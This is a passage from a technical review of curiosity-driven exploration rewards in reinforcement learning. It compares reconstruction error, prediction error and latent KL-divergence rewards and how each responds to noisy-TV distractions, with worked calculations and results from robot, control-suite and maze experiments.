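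A linear VAE shows how large this effect can be. Suppose v is again the noise variance that the decoder assumes, here for each feature. After training, the squared error along each direction in the code equals v. With v = 0.1 and 32 code dimensions, each with a variance of 1, the total squared error is 3.2, or a distance of about 1.8. Injected noise causes nine-tenths of the squared error, so if the agent computed its reward from z = μ, without the noise, the squared error would be only 0.32.

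In this linear case σ is the same for every input, so the noise adds the same amount for a familiar wall as for a familiar TV picture and gives the agent no reason to prefer the wall. The noise also makes the reward less sensitive to further error, because the distance is the square root of the total squared error and rises more slowly as that total grows. An extra squared error of 1 raises the distance by about 0.26 with the noise and by 0.58 without it. This weakens the attraction of a noisy TV and an unexplored room equally.

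The decoder's output range may be another lasting source of error. Oh's group trains the decoder with binary cross-entropy, a loss intended for targets between 0 and 1. If some features exceed 1, a decoder with outputs confined to that range can never match them, with or without injected noise.

The calculation also casts doubt on the special role of blue noise. When the injected noise dominates the error, the distance depends on the size of ε, not its sign, and blue noise alternates mainly in sign. For Gaussian noise, the correlation between neighbouring squared values is the square of the correlation between the values themselves, which gives about 0.93 for red noise, 0.16 for blue and 0 for white. The reward should therefore fluctuate under blue noise almost as it does under white noise. Noise of every colour has nearly the same typical size, so blue noise should not produce smaller rewards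 on average either.

### A constant bonus or a random one

If the noise mainly adds a constant to the reward, it is unlikely to help in MiniGrid, where reaching the goal ends the episode and stops the bonus. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) studied value-based methods, which learn how much future reward each action will bring. It found that adding a positive constant to the reward made agents more conservative, while adding a negative one made them explore more. This result may not carry over to PPO, which works differently, but it doesn't support the idea that a permanently high reward promotes exploration.

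TeCLE's normalisation may subtract each rollout's average reward, which would remove the constant and leave only the variation within the rollout. Once the agent knows a maze well, most of that variation comes from ε, and dividing by the standard deviation scales it up to unit variance. The policy then trains on a largely random reward.

Random rewards can improve exploration without any measure of novelty. In *Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation*, Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025) added zero-mean Gaussian noise to the task reward and gradually reduced it during training. This improved PPO and another standard algorithm on simulated locomotion and manipulation tasks, with both sparse and frequent rewards. They explain that noisy targets push the policy in random directions, so the agent tries a wider range of behaviour. They also point out that early in training nearly every state is new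 and an untrained model's errors are largely random, so a real novelty reward may at first be little better than noise.

*Perturbation-based exploration methods in deep reinforcement learning* (Aenugu, 2020) had raised the same concern about curiosity research in general. A PPO agent that received a random bonus between 0 and 0.1 on about half its steps beat ordinary PPO in 23 of 47 Atari games, with large gains in some, such as Frostbite and Alien. This shows that a few impressive learning curves can arise without any novelty signal. It is not evidence that random bonuses help overall, since the agent did better in slightly fewer than half the games.

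Another of Aenugu's experiments is closer to TeCLE. On a pole-balancing task with sparse rewards, one agent used an autoencoder's error on each state-action pair to favour actions it had rarely tried. A second agent used random numbers instead of those errors. Both did much better than the baseline, and the difference between them was not statistically significant.

Evidence also suggests that noise is not a complete explanation. When Pathak's group replaced ICM's reward with random numbers in Doom, no agent found the vest. Random rewards may be enough in a small maze but useless when the goal is hundreds of steps away. DoorKey lies between these cases, and Oh's group did not test random rewards on it.

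### The features and the action condition

TeCLE's features alone are unlikely to explain its lead, because ICM also learns its features with an inverse model. These features are also unlikely to filter out a TV that changes only after "done", because the change reveals which action the agent took, as with the remote control in the maze of Burda and colleagues. TeCLE's features may even keep more random content than ICM's, because TeCLE has no forward loss to discourage unpredictable features.

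The baselines' small rewards suggest that something other than noise limited ICM's performance. An agent trapped by the TV would keep earning a reward there, whereas a reward close to zero looks more like the boredom that Pathak's group saw in Mario. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two methods measure distance differently and a small reward can still influence the policy after normalisation.

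To test the action condition, Oh's group removed the action from the conditional VAE. This made little difference in DoorKey 8×8, but in DoorKey 16×16 the agent failed to learn without it. They suggest that the action improves reconstruction when there are many possible states. Better reconstruction lowers the reward, though, so it is not clear why this would improve exploration.

The larger maze is also unreliable for this test because TeCLE often failed there even with the action condition. Without the TV, its scores ranged from .019 to .294, depending on β. Neither ablation task included the noisy TV, so the experiment didn't test whether the action condition protects against noise.

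### Controls that would separate the causes

The simplest missing experiment is to train TeCLE as usual but compute the reward from z = μ. This would remove the injected noise from the reward but keep the features, the action condition and the reconstruction. If the agent still learned DoorKey with the TV, reconstruction would be the likely reason, whereas a failure would mean the noise is essential to learning the task.

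A second agent should receive random rewards with the same average, spread and correlation over time as TeCLE's, but unrelated to what the agent observes. Aenugu recommended comparing every structured exploration method with this kind of noise. To isolate the effect of reconstruction, a third agent could combine TeCLE's features with ICM's forward prediction error and add noise of the same size.

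Counting how often each agent chooses "done" would measure directly whether the TV trapped it, which scores alone would still not show. Comparing a TV that shows a few colours with one that shows static would test the main prediction about reconstruction error. The experiments would also need more seeds. If one version succeeds in a third of its runs and another in two-thirds, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level requires about 30 runs of each.

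Two later studies of the noisy TV do not settle the matter, because neither included TeCLE. Hou and colleagues compared their method with six others, including ICM and RND. Bhaskara and Wang compared theirs with RND, visit counts, random exploration and two of Schmidhuber's rewards.

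## Both errors in one agent: robot and control experiments of 2026

TeCLE combined several changes in one agent, which made it hard to tell what reconstruction contributed. In 2026, two groups computed both errors in one agent and also trained versions that used only one of them. DySCOVER, which Zarifis and colleagues published in October, is a simulated robot that has no task and explores to improve its own vision. The agents that Yamani and colleagues published in August use the same two errors to learn control tasks faster. Prediction error did slightly better on the robot, but reconstruction error did better in most of the control tasks.

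### How DySCOVER works

The robot is an industrial arm with a humanlike hand, and a fixed camera films it. In the main experiments the scene contains nothing else, so every change in the image comes from the robot's own movement. The policy's only inputs are codes of the camera images. It receives no joint positions and no task reward.

The autoencoder has no skip connections, and it encodes each frame o_t as a coarse grid of features z_t. Its loss L_V combines the pixel difference between the frame and its reconstruction with a perceptual difference, measured between the two images' features in another network.

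The world model predicts the next code from the current code, the action and a memory of earlier steps. It needs the memory because a single frame does not show how fast the joints are moving.

The policy's reward is a weighted sum of the two models' errors:

r_t = α L_V(o_{t+1}) + β L_W

Here L_W is the world model's error, and the weights α and β keep the two terms at comparable sizes.

Each training cycle begins with ten copies of the simulation running for 400 steps each while the models stay fixed. The policy then trains on these 4,000 steps. Next, the autoencoder trains on frames from a memory of up to 200,000 frames. Finally, the agent re-encodes the stored frames and trains the world model on the new codes. This order reduces the instability that Burda and colleagues saw with VAE features, because the world model can adjust to the new codes before the robot moves again.

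### Keeping reconstruction error out of the prediction error

The world model's error has two parts:

L_W = ℓ_z(z_{t+1}, z̃_{t+1}) + λ ℓ_pix(D(z_{t+1}), D(z̃_{t+1}))

The main part, ℓ_z, is the distance between the actual next code z_{t+1} and the predicted code z̃_{t+1}. The other part, weighted by λ, compares the images decoded from the two codes.

It might seem more natural to compare the decoded prediction with the camera frame itself. But that difference would contain the autoencoder's mistakes as well as the world model's:

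o_{t+1} − D(z̃_{t+1}) = [o_{t+1} − D(z_{t+1})] + [D(z_{t+1}) − D(z̃_{t+1})]

The left bracket is the difference between the frame and its reconstruction, and it would remain even if the world model predicted the code perfectly. On the still wall of random detail in the worked example, a perfect prediction would have an error of 968 against the frame but 0 against the decoded code. If prediction error were measured against the frame, an agent with both rewards would count the autoencoder's blur twice, and an agent with only the prediction reward would still receive much of the reconstruction reward.

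A drawback of this separation is that the world model has no information about objects the code leaves out, such as the key in the worked example. The encoder still influences the size of the prediction reward, because it determines how far apart the codes of two arm positions are.

Training the world model does not change the autoencoder, so the prediction reward can improve the robot's vision only by changing what the robot does and sees.

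### Large, jerky movements and the log-ratio correction

A prediction reward tends to favour large movements. If the world model misjudges every change in the code by 10%, a movement that shifts the code by 1 produces an error of 0.1, and one that shifts it by 10 produces an error of 1. When the reward is the squared error, the larger movement earns a hundred times as much, although the model's relative error is the same.

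Zarifis and colleagues saw this tendency in sample episodes. The policy with the raw prediction reward added made stronger and less smooth movements than the policy with the reconstruction reward alone, which stayed within a fairly limited range of motion. To correct this, they replaced the raw prediction error e with a log-ratio:

r̄ = max(0, log(e + ε) − log(b + ε))

The reference b comes from a small network that estimates the usual prediction error for the current code, action and memory. It trains on errors from earlier cycles, so it changes slowly. The small constant ε keeps the logarithms finite. An error of twice the reference earns log 2, or about 0.69, whether the error is 0.2 against a reference of 0.1 or 20 against 10. A large movement now earns a reward only if its outcome is harder to predict than usual for a movement of that kind. (Bhaskara and Wang also learn a baseline for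 the error, but they subtract it.)

The correction should also reduce the reward from some kinds of noise. Suppose b has settled at the average error. On the TV with eight equally likely pictures, every picture produces an error of 0.875, so the adjusted reward is 0. If the TV instead shows one picture 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the error is 0.02 for the common picture and 1.62 for the rare one, with an average of 0.18. The rare picture then earns log 9, or about 2.2. The common picture earns 0 because the maximum in the formula prevents negative rewards, so the agent receives an average of about 0.22 per step for as long as it watches.

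The ratio also discards the absolute size of the error. Apart from the effect of ε, a tiny error that doubles produces the same reward as a large one that doubles, even if the tiny error makes no visible difference to the image.

### Image error after 10 million steps

The test of DySCOVER measured how well its autoencoder reconstructed 3,000 frames not used in training. The frames showed the robot in random positions and were the same for every agent. The table gives the mean squared error after 10 million steps, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

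| Reward during exploration | Image error (× 10⁻⁴) | Compared with reconstruction reward |
|---|---|---|
| None, random actions | 4.08 | 25.9% higher |
| Reconstruction error | 3.24 | – |
| Prediction error | 3.12 | 3.7% lower |
| Both, raw prediction error | 3.02 | 6.8% lower |
| Both, adjusted prediction error | 2.77 | 14.5% lower |

These differences are small in absolute terms. An error of 3.24 × 10⁻⁴ means that a typical pixel is off by about 1.8% of the full brightness range, and 2.77 × 10⁻⁴ means about 1.7%. But the difference in training time is clearer, because the agent with both rewards and the adjusted prediction term needed only about 4 million steps to reach the level that the reconstruction agent reached after 10 million.

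The agent with only the prediction reward did at least about as well as the reconstruction agent, even though the test measured reconstruction. A likely reason is that a high reconstruction error does not always mean there is much left to learn. If the code has no room for the detail in a complicated hand position, the robot can hold that position and keep earning the reconstruction reward. The prediction reward fades when the robot holds still, because the next frame is easy to predict. Holding such positions would also explain the reconstruction agent's limited range of motion.

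The 3.7% gap between the agent with only the reconstruction reward and the agent with only the prediction reward may be due to chance. Zarifis and colleagues repeated the main experiments with three random seeds and found a standard deviation of 1.76% of the mean for the reconstruction agent and 4.11% for the full DySCOVER agent. They give no figure for the prediction agent. The gap is about 1.5 times the standard deviation of the difference between two single runs if the prediction agent's results vary as little as the reconstruction agent's, and about 0.9 times if they vary as much as DySCOVER's. Comparing averages over three runs would raise these ratios to about 2.6 and 1.5, but three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation.

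The 14.5% improvement is much more secure, at about 3.7 standard deviations even for single runs. Its source is less clear, because no agent received the adjusted prediction reward alone. Adding the reconstruction reward to the raw prediction reward lowered the error only from 3.12 to 3.02, while adjusting the prediction term lowered it from 3.02 to 2.77. The adjusted prediction reward might do just as well without the reconstruction reward.

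The full system's error was also 15.3% lower than the reconstruction agent's with a memory of only 16,000 frames, and 9.5% lower with a different arm, a Franka. In a preliminary test with another gripper, the difference after 2 million steps was only about 3%, which could again be chance.

### What happens when objects move

Zarifis and colleagues then put objects into the scene and trained the agents for another million steps. The full DySCOVER agent ended with an image error 9.7% lower than the reconstruction agent's. Part of this lead came from starting with a better autoencoder. When a reconstruction agent started with DySCOVER's autoencoder, its error was still 5.2% higher than DySCOVER's. This control makes it more likely that the prediction reward helped during the new training, although DySCOVER may also have benefited from the policy it had learned earlier.

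On a further set of frames, DySCOVER's error was 24.3% lower for pixels showing the robot and 17.0% lower for pixels showing objects, but only 5.6% lower over the whole image. An average over all pixels therefore hides much of the improvement in the parts of the scene that move.

DySCOVER also handled the objects more than the reconstruction agent did. It moved objects by more than 5 centimetres an average of 5.5 times per training cycle, compared with 4.6 times for the reconstruction agent. Its average maximum displacement was 17.9 centimetres, compared with 12.2, and it moved the objects in slightly more varied directions.

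One sample episode suggests why. The prediction reward often rose while an object was moving, but the reconstruction reward did not follow these movements. This fits the earlier example of a new transition between familiar frames. The camera shows the objects whether or not the robot touches them, so an object that is hard to reconstruct adds to the reconstruction reward even while it stands still. But the world model can still be wrong about whether, and how far, a push will move the object.

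The reconstruction reward can still encourage a push that turns an object to show an unfamiliar side. The reward trace from one episode is also too little evidence to tell how often the two signals disagree.

An earlier system, *Push, See, Predict* (2025), used prediction error to choose informative pushes. According to Zarifis and colleagues, it divided each image into a fixed number of objects and chose among predefined pushing actions. It was mainly compared with random or hand-designed data collection. DySCOVER needs neither the object division nor the predefined pushes. It is also compared with a robot that is already curious, which is a harder test of the prediction reward.

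A prediction-based reward does not always lead a robot to touch objects. In *Tactile Curiosity Drives Robot Interaction*, Iten, Proshkin and colleagues (2026) rewarded a simulated gripper for disagreement among several forward models, which is another way to estimate what the models have yet to learn. When the reward used only visual or other internal features, the gripper rarely engaged with the object. When it included disagreement about touch-sensor readings, the gripper grasped the object much more often. Iten and colleagues point out that uncertainty can also be high for erratic movements through empty space.

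DySCOVER may have avoided this problem because its robot had already trained for 10 million steps without objects. By the time the objects appeared, the world model had learned much about the robot's own movements, so contact with the objects made up a larger share of the remaining error.

### Novelty and surprise as scores for replay

Yamani and colleagues worked on five tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite: balancing a pole on a cart, spinning an object with a finger, catching a ball in a cup, walking on two legs, and running. An autoencoder compresses the camera images into 200 numbers, and the policy acts on this code. Its reconstruction error and the error of a set of forward models give two scores:

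novelty = 1 − SSIM(o_t, D(E(o_t)))

surprise = MSE(z_{t+1}, ẑ_{t+1})

SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images patch by patch and equals 1 when they are identical. MSE is the mean squared error, here between the actual next code z_{t+1} and ẑ_{t+1}, the average of the forward models' predictions, which is more stable than a single prediction.

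The scores come from an earlier system by the same laboratory. In *Image-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsically Motivated Stimuli*, Valencia, Williams and colleagues (2024) added both to the task reward with equal weight. They chose SSIM because they considered it more consistent than mean squared error at recognising similar images. The curiosity rewards helped most on complex or sparse-reward tasks and made little difference on easier ones. A real two-fingered gripper learned to turn a valve to a target angle after about 11 hours of practice. The same agent without the curiosity rewards struggled when the valve started each episode at a random angle. These experiments always used both curiosity rewards or neither, so the results do not show which one mattered.

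Yamani and colleagues used the scores for experience replay as well. Their agent stores past steps in a memory and trains on samples from it. Ordinary replay gives every stored step the same chance of selection. Their method, NSPER, instead selects step i with probability

p(i) = σ_i^0.7 / Σ_k σ_k^0.7

where the priority σ_i is the sum of novelty and surprise, plus a small constant. A step with ten times the priority of another is about five times as likely to be selected. NSPER uses the scores only for this selection. A second version, NSPER+R, also adds them to the task reward.

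The team ran every method with five random seeds for a million steps and compared average task rewards. NSPER+R did best overall. The clearest exception was the running task, Cheetah-Run. The best method there was an older form of replay that favours steps on which the agent misjudged future rewards, and NSPER came close behind.

The team also trained agents that used only one of the two scores. In replay, novelty alone beat surprise alone on most tasks, and the combination did better than either. Adding surprise to the task reward made little difference on most tasks and lowered performance on Cheetah-Run. In the 2024 system, by contrast, novelty and surprise together had improved performance on Cheetah-Run. That system sampled its memory uniformly, so its agent had more to gain from an additional reward.

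Differences in scale may explain why surprise had so little effect as a reward. Multiplying every priority by the same number doesn't change p(i), apart from the effect of the small constant, but the size of a reward does matter. If the prediction for each number in the code is off by 0.05, surprise is only 0.0025, while rewards in these tasks can reach 1 per step. Novelty could easily be a hundred times larger than surprise, and the two are added without weighting.

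Cheetah-Run may be an exception because fast movement changes the image a lot between steps, which tends to increase prediction error. Surprise could then reward stumbling or thrashing more than a steady run, much as the raw prediction reward encouraged jerky movements in DySCOVER. Yamani and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### Why different signals did better

DySCOVER has no task reward, so its curiosity reward has to produce all of the robot's movement, and prediction error encourages the robot to keep moving. In the control tasks, agents are already rewarded for walking, running or spinning an object, so prediction error adds less and can distract them from the task.

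A score used as a reward changes what the agent does next, whereas a score used as a replay priority only selects from what the agent has already done. Novelty selects frames that the autoencoder reconstructs poorly. If the autoencoder trains on the same samples as the policy, these frames improve its code, which directly benefits the policy. Surprise selects steps that the forward models predict poorly, but the policy does not use those models to choose its actions.

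The experiments also measure success differently. DySCOVER's measure is image error, so it has to picture the arm accurately in many positions, while a control agent can score well with a code that leaves out everything irrelevant to its task.

A larger comparison confirms that the choice of task and measure can change the ranking. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) tested 24 intrinsic rewards with Dreamer-type world models. They let each agent explore without a task reward, then measured how useful its world model was for learning tasks. In a game about gathering resources and crafting tools, plain prediction error did very well when the agents learned the task inside the world model, without further practice in the game. When the agents could practise for another 500,000 steps, the best reward combined short-term and long-term novelty.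 Other rewards led on simulated robots that received joint readings instead of images.

Across nine settings, plain prediction error in the world model's own code brought an average gain of 17.7%, compared with 12.8% for ICM. Curiosity rewards did best overall with a world model that learned by reconstructing its observations. Because that model used reconstruction only for training, these results do not show whether reconstruction error or prediction error is the better reward. They are consistent with using reconstruction to shape the code and prediction error to guide exploration.

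### No test with a noise source

Neither DySCOVER nor NSPER was tested with a noisy TV, so their results do not show which reward is more robust to noise. Combining the raw errors may even make an agent more vulnerable. With squared error and a code that preserves distances, the two errors on entirely unpredictable content add up to its total variance, as shown earlier. An agent that weights them equally therefore receives the full variance as reward, whatever the size of its code.

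DySCOVER's adjusted prediction term should work better, since it would add little reward for static or for eight equally likely pictures. The reward would then come mainly from the reconstruction error, which is high for static.

The SSIM score in NSPER limits the reward for strong noise but increases the reward for faint noise. Suppose the autoencoder replaces a grainy patch with a flat patch of the same average brightness. With the usual constants and pixel values between 0 and 1, novelty is then v/(v + 0.0009), where v is the variance of the grain. Black-and-white static has a variance of 0.25 and scores almost 1. Weaker grain with a variance of 0.01 still scores 0.92, although its squared error is 25 times smaller. A dim, grainy corner could therefore attract an agent almost as strongly as a screen full of static.

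The real gripper of Valencia and colleagues had to cope with webcam noise and changing light, but it could do little to seek them out because the camera was mounted on its frame and pointed at the valve. DySCOVER's camera is also fixed, so a TV in the background would add about the same reward whatever the arm did, unless the arm blocked the view. A stricter test would give the robot a switch that changes the picture on a screen, as in the maze of Burda and colleagues.

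## Rewards measured inside the latent space: hidden-state curiosity and bottlenecks trained to ignore noise

The curiosity rewards in DySCOVER and NSPER compare two images or two codes, and random observations can keep the difference large. An agent can instead measure how much an observation changes a probability distribution over codes. Variational state encoding did this with a fixed prior, so a rare state kept its reward even after it became predictable. Several later agents replace the fixed prior with a prediction made from the past, so the reward fades once the model can predict the next observation. What the decoder has to produce determines what information the code must contain, and therefore whether the reward also fades in front of a noisy TV.

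### Hidden-state curiosity

*Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration without Harm from Observational Noise* (Tinker, Doya and Tani, 2024) uses a reward called hidden-state curiosity. It comes from a variational recurrent neural network, roughly a VAE with a memory.

The memory h_{t−1} summarises everything up to the previous step. One network takes this memory and the last action and outputs a predicted distribution p(z_t) over the code, with a mean and a standard deviation for each of its 32 numbers. When the observation o_t arrives, a second network takes the same inputs plus o_t and outputs a corrected distribution q(z_t). The model draws a code from q(z_t) and uses it to update the memory. A decoder then predicts the next observation, o_{t+1}, from the updated memory and the next action.

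The reward for an action is the size of the correction that follows it:

r_t = KL(q(z_{t+1}) ‖ p(z_{t+1}))

In practice, Tinker's group limit this reward to the range from 0 to 1. Training the model minimises

β KL(q(z_t) ‖ p(z_t)) − E[log p(o_{t+1} | z_t)]

with β = 0.03. The same KL divergence appears in the reward and in the loss, so the policy seeks out corrections while the model learns to make them unnecessary.

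Unlike reconstruction error, the reward also responds to new transitions between familiar images. For example, the first press of the slide projector's button produces a large correction, which shrinks as the model learns what the button does.

### Why independent noise can earn nothing

Like the squared errors in the worked example, the average reward splits into a part that training can remove and a part that it cannot. For a given memory h and action a, averaging over everything that could happen next gives

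E_o[KL(q(z|h,a,o) ‖ p(z|h,a))] = I(z; o | h, a) + KL(q̄(z|h,a) ‖ p(z|h,a))

Here q̄ is the average of the corrected distributions over all possible observations. Training can reduce the last term to zero by moving the prediction p to q̄. What remains is I(z; o | h, a), the mutual information between the code and the observation given the memory and the action. This remainder includes only the part of the outcome that gets into the code, whereas the remainder for forward prediction error was the variance of the outcome itself.

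Suppose the observation is TV static, with every pixel redrawn at random at each step. If the encoder outputs the same distribution for every pattern, the code contains no information about the pattern, and the reward is zero.

Tinker's training loss pushes the encoder towards this solution. The code for o_t is useful only for predicting o_{t+1}, and the static in one frame is unrelated to the static in the next. Encoding the static would raise the KL term without improving any prediction, so the best code leaves it out for any positive β. The decoder still can't predict the next frame's static, so an agent with the same model but a prediction-error reward would keep receiving 1,000 per frame on 1,000 pixels of static.

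### Mazes with walls that change colour

Tinker and colleagues tested both rewards in simulated mazes. The agent has the body of a duck. It observes its speed and an 8 by 8 pixel image with colour and distance, then chooses how far to turn and how fast to move. An episode lasts at most 30 steps, and the agent receives a penalty of 1 for failing to leave the maze and for hitting a wall.

One maze is a T with two exits. The left exit is close and gives a reward of 1. The right exit is farther away, behind an obstacle, and gives 0 or 10 with equal chance, an average of 5. The agent has to pass up an easy reward to discover the better one. In another experiment, the agents trained for 500 episodes on a T-maze with one junction, then 2,000 on a maze with two levels of junctions and 4,000 on one with three. The correct exit moved each time the maze grew.

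For the noise test, walls near the wrong exits changed to random colours at every step. These walls gave the agent a particular place to get stuck, unlike noise spread over every image. The test compared six types of agent: one without an intrinsic reward, one rewarded for varied actions, and four with prediction-error or hidden-state curiosity, each with and without the reward for varied actions. The group trained 360 agents of each type with the changing walls and 360 without.

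In the maze with two rewarding exits, both types of prediction-error agent chose the correct exit less often when the walls changed. In the growing maze, the changing walls hurt the plain prediction-error agents at all three stages and hurt those with the reward for varied actions at two stages. These differences were significant at the 99% level. Some of the agents walked in circles and kept returning to the changing walls. Neither type of hidden-state agent did significantly worse with the changing walls in any maze.

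The comparison is not entirely even, because Tinker's group describe the upper limit of 1 only for hidden-state curiosity. But the limit alone would not have made the correct exit more rewarding than a wall. With later rewards discounted by 10% per step, an agent that earned 1 per step in front of a wall for a whole episode would collect about 9.6, well above the average of 5 at the correct exit. The hidden-state agents' success therefore suggests that they earned much less than 1 per step at the walls.

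The walls changed at every step, so recording a colour did not help predict the next frame. Tinker's group found their settings by extensive trial and error and recommend further study of how the weight on curiosity, the size of the code and β affect the response to noise.

### Latent Bayesian Surprise

*Curiosity-Driven Exploration via Latent Bayesian Surprise* (Mazzaglia, Catal and colleagues, 2022) uses the same form of reward with a different decoder. Its model predicts a distribution over codes, p(z_{t+1}|s_t, a_t), from the current state and action. After the next state arrives, the model outputs a corrected distribution, q(z_{t+1}|s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), and the reward is the KL divergence between the two. The decoder has to reconstruct s_{t+1}, the state the encoder has just received, whereas the decoder in Tinker's model has to predict the state after that.

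With curiosity as the only reward, the method explored well. In Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, Mazzaglia's group divided the possible states into regions, and the agent visited about 73% of them, compared with about 60% for ICM. The method also had the best average score in five of nine video games (Super Mario Bros. and eight Atari games). For these games, the decoder reconstructed the features of a fixed random network instead of pixels.

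Changing the decoder makes a difference only when observations are random, because a decoder that has to reconstruct a random picture needs information about which picture appeared.

### Eight pictures and a reward of log 8

Consider again the TV that shows one of eight familiar pictures at random. Suppose the code records which picture appeared, each picture has its own region of the code, and the predicted distribution gives each region a probability of 1/8. When a picture appears, the corrected distribution moves entirely into that picture's region, where it is eight times as dense as the prediction. The logarithm of this ratio is the same everywhere in the region, so

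KL(q ‖ p) = log 8 ≈ 2.08 nats

The decoder reconstructs every picture with zero error, and the model's predictions are as good as possible because it assigns equal probability to each of the eight pictures. Even so, the reward stays at 2.08 nats for as long as the agent watches.

More generally, when the code identifies the outcome, this reward becomes −log p(outcome), the surprisal that forward prediction error comes from. Mazzaglia's group argue that, unlike surprisal, their reward avoids random states because it equals a surprisal-like term minus the entropy of q. However, q describes the code after the observation has arrived. Once the agent has seen the picture on the TV, q has little uncertainty left, so the entropy term subtracts almost nothing.

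The calculation assumes that the regions for different pictures don't overlap. If they do, the code carries less than log 8 and the reward is lower. It also assumes that the predicted distribution can form eight separate clusters. Both models above use a single bell curve instead, and the mismatch adds to the average reward, so log 8 is the minimum for a code that identifies the picture.

The most important assumption is that recording the picture lowers the total training loss. Suppose the pictures are vectors of length 1, as before, and the decoder assumes a noise variance v in each pixel. Recording the picture adds 2.08β to the loss, but it also lowers the squared error by 0.875, which reduces the loss by 0.875/(2v). The total therefore falls when βv is below about 0.21. If the TV has more contrast, so that each picture has a squared length of 100, the threshold rises to about 21. The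 encoder may therefore ignore a faint TV but record a bright one, which then produces the full reward.

The same product, βv, determines whether static produces a reward. Suppose a decoder has to rebuild the current frame, and the static has variance 1 per pixel. If βv is 1 or more, the code leaves out the static and the reward is zero. With βv = 0.1, a code of 32 numbers would give a reward of about 37 nats per frame, the same as with a fixed prior.

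A decoder that predicts the next frame avoids the problem with the eight pictures only if they change at every step. If the TV holds each picture for ten frames and the models know when a change is due, the current picture helps to predict the next frame, so Tinker's code should record it. Each change then produces a correction of 2.08 nats, which the limit would cut to 1. The table compares the values the rewards settle at without the limit and with the pictures in the code. The row for static assumes that none of the static gets into the code.

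| Observation | Forward prediction error | Reconstruction error | KL, decoder rebuilds current frame | KL, decoder predicts next frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random picture, new every frame | 0.875 | 0 | 2.08 nats | 0 |
| Random picture, new every ten frames (average per frame) | 0.09 | 0 | 0.21 nats | 0.21 nats |
| Eight pictures in a fixed order | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Static | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

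Reconstruction error and the KL reward can therefore fail on different kinds of noise. The autoencoder reconstructs random pictures without error if they fit into the code, but they keep the KL reward high. Static that doesn't fit keeps the reconstruction error high and can leave the KL reward at zero. Adding the two rewards would make an agent vulnerable to both kinds of noise.

### Information about the world and information about the last frame

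Both groups link their rewards to Bayesian surprise, but the term usually refers to something that fades on a random TV. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines it as the information that new data provide about the unknown parameters of the environment. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) writes the corresponding reward as

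r_t = KL(p(θ | h_t, s_t) ‖ p(θ | h_t))

where θ stands for the parameters and h_t for the history so far. On the TV, θ would be the probabilities of the eight pictures. An agent that starts out ignorant of them learns about 7/(2N) nats from each further frame after N frames, or 0.0035 nats after a thousand. A KL divergence over z does not have to shrink in this way, because θ stays the same from frame to frame but every frame has a new z.

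Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, prove a related result for a machine whose alarm rings once after an unknown delay or never. At the start, the agent chooses permanently between two modes. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and leaves the machine's display off. Play keeps the display on, showing random digits and colours according to a rule the agent already knows. An agent that maximises discounted surprisal always chooses play, even though it can learn nothing from the display. An agent that maximises discounted information about which world it is in always chooses inspection.

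If a code records each digit and colour on the display, its KL reward equals the surprisal, and the argument made by Viteri's group applies, although they did not analyse codes. Their argument concerns policies that are already optimal for their reward, so it doesn't depend on how well an agent learns.

Measuring information about θ takes a lot of computation in a neural network, which makes the code an appealing alternative. In a forerunner of hidden-state curiosity, Kawahara and colleagues compared the distribution of the model's weights before and after learning from an observation. According to Tinker's group, this gives only one value for a whole batch of experience unless the agent repeats the calculation for each step. A KL divergence over the code takes a single pass through the network.

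### What the experiments cover

The closest test to the eight-picture TV comes from Mazzaglia and colleagues. They trained their model on pairs of handwritten digits in which a 0 is always followed by a 1, and a 1 is followed by any digit from 2 to 9. They then divided the average reward for pairs starting with 1 by the average for pairs starting with 0, so a ratio near one means that the random digit earns about the same reward as the predictable one. The ratio approached one for Latent Bayesian Surprise but stayed higher for ICM and random network distillation.

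The ratio could be close to one even if the log 8 calculation is correct, because the handwriting also varies and even a predictable 1 has details that the model cannot predict. If the code used 20 nats for those details in every image, the random digit would raise the reward from 20 to 22.08, a ratio of only 1.1. The ratio would also approach one if the code recorded almost nothing in either case. The reward in nats would distinguish these explanations, but Mazzaglia's group report only the ratio.

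They also tested the method on Mountain Car with a remote control. The remote is an extra action that replaces an additional number in the observation with a random value between −1 and 1. In one version the car freezes while the agent uses the remote, and in the other it keeps rolling without power. The table shows the percentage of 100 regions that each agent visited, averaged over eight runs.

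| Method | No noise | Car freezes | Car rolls on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Bayesian Surprise | 91.8 | 82.4 | 87.0 |
| Information about the model's weights (VIME) | 89.6 | 69.4 | 84.1 |
| Disagreement among several forward models | 90.9 | 68.8 | 77.4 |
| ICM | 91.8 | 28.8 | 17.3 |
| Random network distillation | 67.4 | 30.8 | 28.4 |
| Random actions | 15.0 | 11.5 | 12.6 |

The remote wastes steps even when it doesn't attract the agent, so random actions also covered 23% and 16% less ground with the remote than without it. Latent Bayesian Surprise covered only 10% and 5% less, so the remote did not trap it, while ICM covered 69% and 81% less.

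This is strong evidence for the method, and the product βv offers a possible explanation. A random value between −1 and 1 has a variance of 1/3. If βv is larger than that, the number isn't worth recording and produces no reward. With βv = 0.01, it would produce a reward of about 1.75 nats each time. The code can still include the car's position without a penalty, because the predicted distribution already accounts for it. A stricter test would increase the range of the random number until the code had to record it.

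The log 8 problem seems most likely in world-model agents, because many of them learn by reconstructing the current frame. Zhang's group found that DreamerV3's latent code recorded a shape's random position almost perfectly, which would keep a KL reward high. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) gives DreamerV3's training loss, which counts any KL divergence below 1 nat as 1 nat, so reducing the divergence further does not lower the loss. A curiosity reward based on that divergence may therefore stay above zero even in a familiar and predictable room.

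*DREAMer-VXS* (Chakraborty, 2025) describes a Dreamer-type agent for a simulated vehicle that maps its surroundings with a laser scanner. Its curiosity reward is half the KL divergence between the corrected and the predicted code, added to a task reward for covering new ground without collisions. Removing the curiosity reward lowered the agent's exploration score from 210 to 130 and its total reward from 315.8 to 295.3. The exploration score is hard to interpret because Chakraborty defines it as a weighted percentage of the area explored, yet it exceeds 100.

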